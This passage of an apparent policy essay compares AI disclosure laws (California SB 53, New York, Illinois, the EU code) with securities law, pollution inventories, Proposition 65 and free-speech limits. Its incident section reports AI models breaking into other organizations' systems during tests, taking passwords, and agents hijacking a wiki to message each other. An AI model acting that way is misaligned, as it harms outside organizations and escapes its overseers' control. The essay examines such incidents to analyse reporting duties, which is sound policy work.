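The EU relies even more on confidential reports. Companies that sign the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. In the framework they give the AI Office, they must estimate when they will build a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and they may express the estimate as a probability distribution. This estimate is closer to a probability of catastrophe than anything Item 105 requires.

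### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois copied both the ban and the exception.

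In some ways the ban is stricter than Rule 10b-5. The attorney general need not show that anyone traded shares, relied on the statement or lost money, and the ban covers interviews as well as formal reports. Good faith alone is not a defense. A chief executive who denied a model's dangers without having read the test results might escape a claim under Rule 10b-5, as in the earlier nerve agent example. To escape one under SB 53, the company would need to have acted reasonably, as well as in good faith, in letting the executive make that denial without checking.

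The exception matters most for forecasts and estimates. A developer that sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, and can show how it arrived at the number, should be protected even if the true risk was far higher. This resembles the *Omnicare* rule on opinions. None of the three laws defines "materially", though. The investor's test is hard to apply here because an investor and someone living near a laboratory would consider different facts important.

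A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is a sound worry for interviews and blog posts, where silence is legal, as it usually is under *Macquarie*. It is less of a worry for the framework and the transparency reports, which a large developer must publish. But a company can satisfy those requirements with a short summary, and each extra detail is another statement that the attorney general could call misleading.

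California can fine a large developer only up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's investors could in theory recover up to about $81.3 billion for a false prospectus. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban but not to the penalty clause. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and narrowed the definition of an incident mostly to events that cause actual harm.

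A developer with €50 billion in worldwide turnover could face a European fine of €1.5 billion. According to The Next Web, a lawyer at Sidley Austin says the Commission can also fine a company for misleading answers, even if it broke no other rule.

From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an outside firm every year to check its compliance. The developer must give the firm its unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the firm's report within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the ban on misleading statements in the same section as the duties the auditor must check. The auditor should therefore examine whether the company has told the truth about catastrophic risk. Nobody has to make that check for the risk factors in an annual report. The audit does not certify that a model is safe, and a company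 could pass by following a weak framework.

### One set of incidents under each law

Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems four times in 2026 during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its records on July 23, found three of the break-ins the next day and published an account on July 30. The earliest of those three dated from April. Anthropic later reported that in August it had found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

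SB 53 was in force but probably did not require a report. Unless someone is injured or killed, an incident must be reported only if it causes catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The models took passwords and reached a database, but the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, and Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to evade its oversight. Some of the models may also have fallen below the law's computing threshold. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so their laws would not have required a report either.

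The EU code probably did. A company that signs it, as Anthropic did in 2025, agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The initial report must give the dates, the victims, the model and the chain of events. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

| Law | Report required for the three incidents found on July 24? | Deadline if so | Recipient |
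|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | August 8 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not | July 27 | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, had it been in force | Probably not | July 27 | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU code | Probably | July 29 | AI Office |
| Securities law, had Anthropic been listed | Only if the break-ins fell under an item on Form 8-K | July 30 | The public |

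Anthropic could still contest the European duty. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". Anthropic had meant these tests to be simulations, and no court has decided how the exemption applies to a simulation that reaches the real internet by mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken into another company's systems, did both inform EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Foo reported on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with the two companies. The Commission could not have fined them then, because its powers to do so began two days later.

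It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company has met a reporting deadline, as a separate European case shows. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The AI Act required the company to report any serious incident "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

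The deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in, and a company that never searched its records might never have to report anything. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in publicly on July 21. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, in confidence, Anthropic might not have looked. Public disclosure can therefore protect people who never read it, because other developers learn from it what to look for.

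### The Toxics Release Inventory

Public disclosure has a longer record in pollution control. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed a law that requires American factories to report their annual releases of each listed chemical into the air, water and ground, but does not limit those releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant as the Toxics Release Inventory.

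Reported releases fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, according to *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* (Fung and O'Rourke 2000). *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The chemical company Monsanto had already promised in 1988, with the first reports due, to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent within about four years.

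Some of the decline was probably not real. Factories report their own releases, which they may estimate, and can leave out any chemical they use in less than a set amount. In *What Do We Really Know?*, Bennear (2008) calculated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below those thresholds and stopped reporting. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' figures with readings from EPA air monitors, which did not always show the large drops the companies had reported. New pollution laws also took effect in the same years, so the real improvement cannot all be attributed to the inventory.

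Even if the true effect was half as large, it would be impressive for a law that only requires companies to publish numbers. Companies reported how many pounds of each listed chemical each plant released, so a newspaper could rank the worst polluters in its county. The state AI laws require no comparable number. They could, for example, require every developer to publish its models' scores on the same test of how much they help with biological weapons, and how long outside testers needed to get past each model's safeguards. The doubts about the inventory suggest that somebody other than the developer should check the results, as the EPA's monitors did for air pollution.

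### California's Proposition 65

California voters approved a very different disclosure law in 1986. Proposition 65 requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business does not have to warn people about a carcinogen if it can show that lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people.

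Under California's Proposition 65, a business can be fined up to $2,500 a day for a missing warning, but posting an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. Anyone may sue on the public's behalf and keep a quarter of the penalty. Proving that an exposure is small enough to need no warning takes expensive tests, so many businesses put up a sign instead. Californians see the same warning in parking garages, hotels and restaurants, and can't tell from it whether a danger is serious or trivial. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans roast, and the state had to exempt coffee the next year.

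The law has still made some products safer. The maker of Liquid Paper, a correction fluid, removed a toxic solvent rather than put a warning on the bottle. Manufacturers can often avoid a warning by changing a product's ingredients, which also protects people who ignore warnings and buyers in other states.

The AI laws create nearly the opposite incentives. Only the government can enforce them, and the penalties are low, so developers have little reason to warn the public excessively but also less to fear if they leave something out. Legislators who let private citizens sue would have to penalize unnecessary warnings or define precisely what a developer must report. Otherwise every chatbot might carry a notice that AI could end humanity, and readers couldn't tell from it which models were the most dangerous.

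### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The students saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the student's estimate was accurate and others more when it was high. They told some of the students in the second group about their adviser's conflict of interest.

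Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. The students discounted the advice when they knew of the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and may also have exaggerated more because they expected the students to discount their advice.

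A developer is an adviser with a conflict of interest, because it judges whether its own model is safe and earns money by releasing it. Its executives might feel entitled to take more risk after warning the public of catastrophe. This is speculation, since students guessing the value of coins are in a very different position from a company deciding whether to release a model, and disclosing a conflict is different from disclosing a danger. The effect also depends on whether people can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it.

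The experiments suggest that removing conflicts is better than just disclosing them. Illinois removes some conflicts by forbidding the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, or to agree on payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again the next year.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what American governments can force a company to say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, they can fairly easily require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. Courts examine other compelled statements more strictly.

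The rule on minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo failed that stricter examination in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). Two of the three appeals judges held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because companies made the statements in reports and on their websites, not in advertising. The two judges also said the rule would have failed even under *Zauderer*, because the government had not shown that the statements would reduce violence in the Congo, and because a company that had to say its products were not found to be "conflict free" was in effect calling them "ethically tainted". The third judge considered the statement factual and would have upheld the rule.

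The SEC had acknowledged that the rule served a humanitarian purpose and was not meant to bring investors measurable economic benefits. Courts have long accepted disclosure requirements that protect investors, so a duty to tell the public about a danger may be easier to challenge in court than a duty to tell shareholders about it.

Two later decisions bear on AI more directly. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked Proposition 65 warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators disagreed with the claim that it probably causes cancer. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court thought the requirement forced companies to give opinions on contested political questions. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to take a position on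 whether AI threatens humanity, a question on which experts disagree at least as much as they do about glyphosate.

California would have good replies. SB 53 does not dictate any warning, and it lets each developer set its own thresholds and report its own results. The Supreme Court has said that it does not question long-accepted health and safety warnings. The ban on misleading statements may be more vulnerable where it covers public debate. If a chief executive writes in a newspaper that fears of extinction are foolish, that is political speech as much as commercial speech, and the Constitution protects even some false political speech.

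xAI brought an early challenge to an AI transparency law in December 2025, though not to SB 53. It sued over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The company argued that this compelled it to speak and gave away its trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. The federal government may bring challenges of its own. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to identify laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment.

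These cases give legislators a reason to ask developers for measurements rather than statements that their models are dangerous. A state could more easily defend a rule requiring developers to publish a model's score on a named test than one requiring them to call the model a threat to humanity, and the public would learn more from the score.
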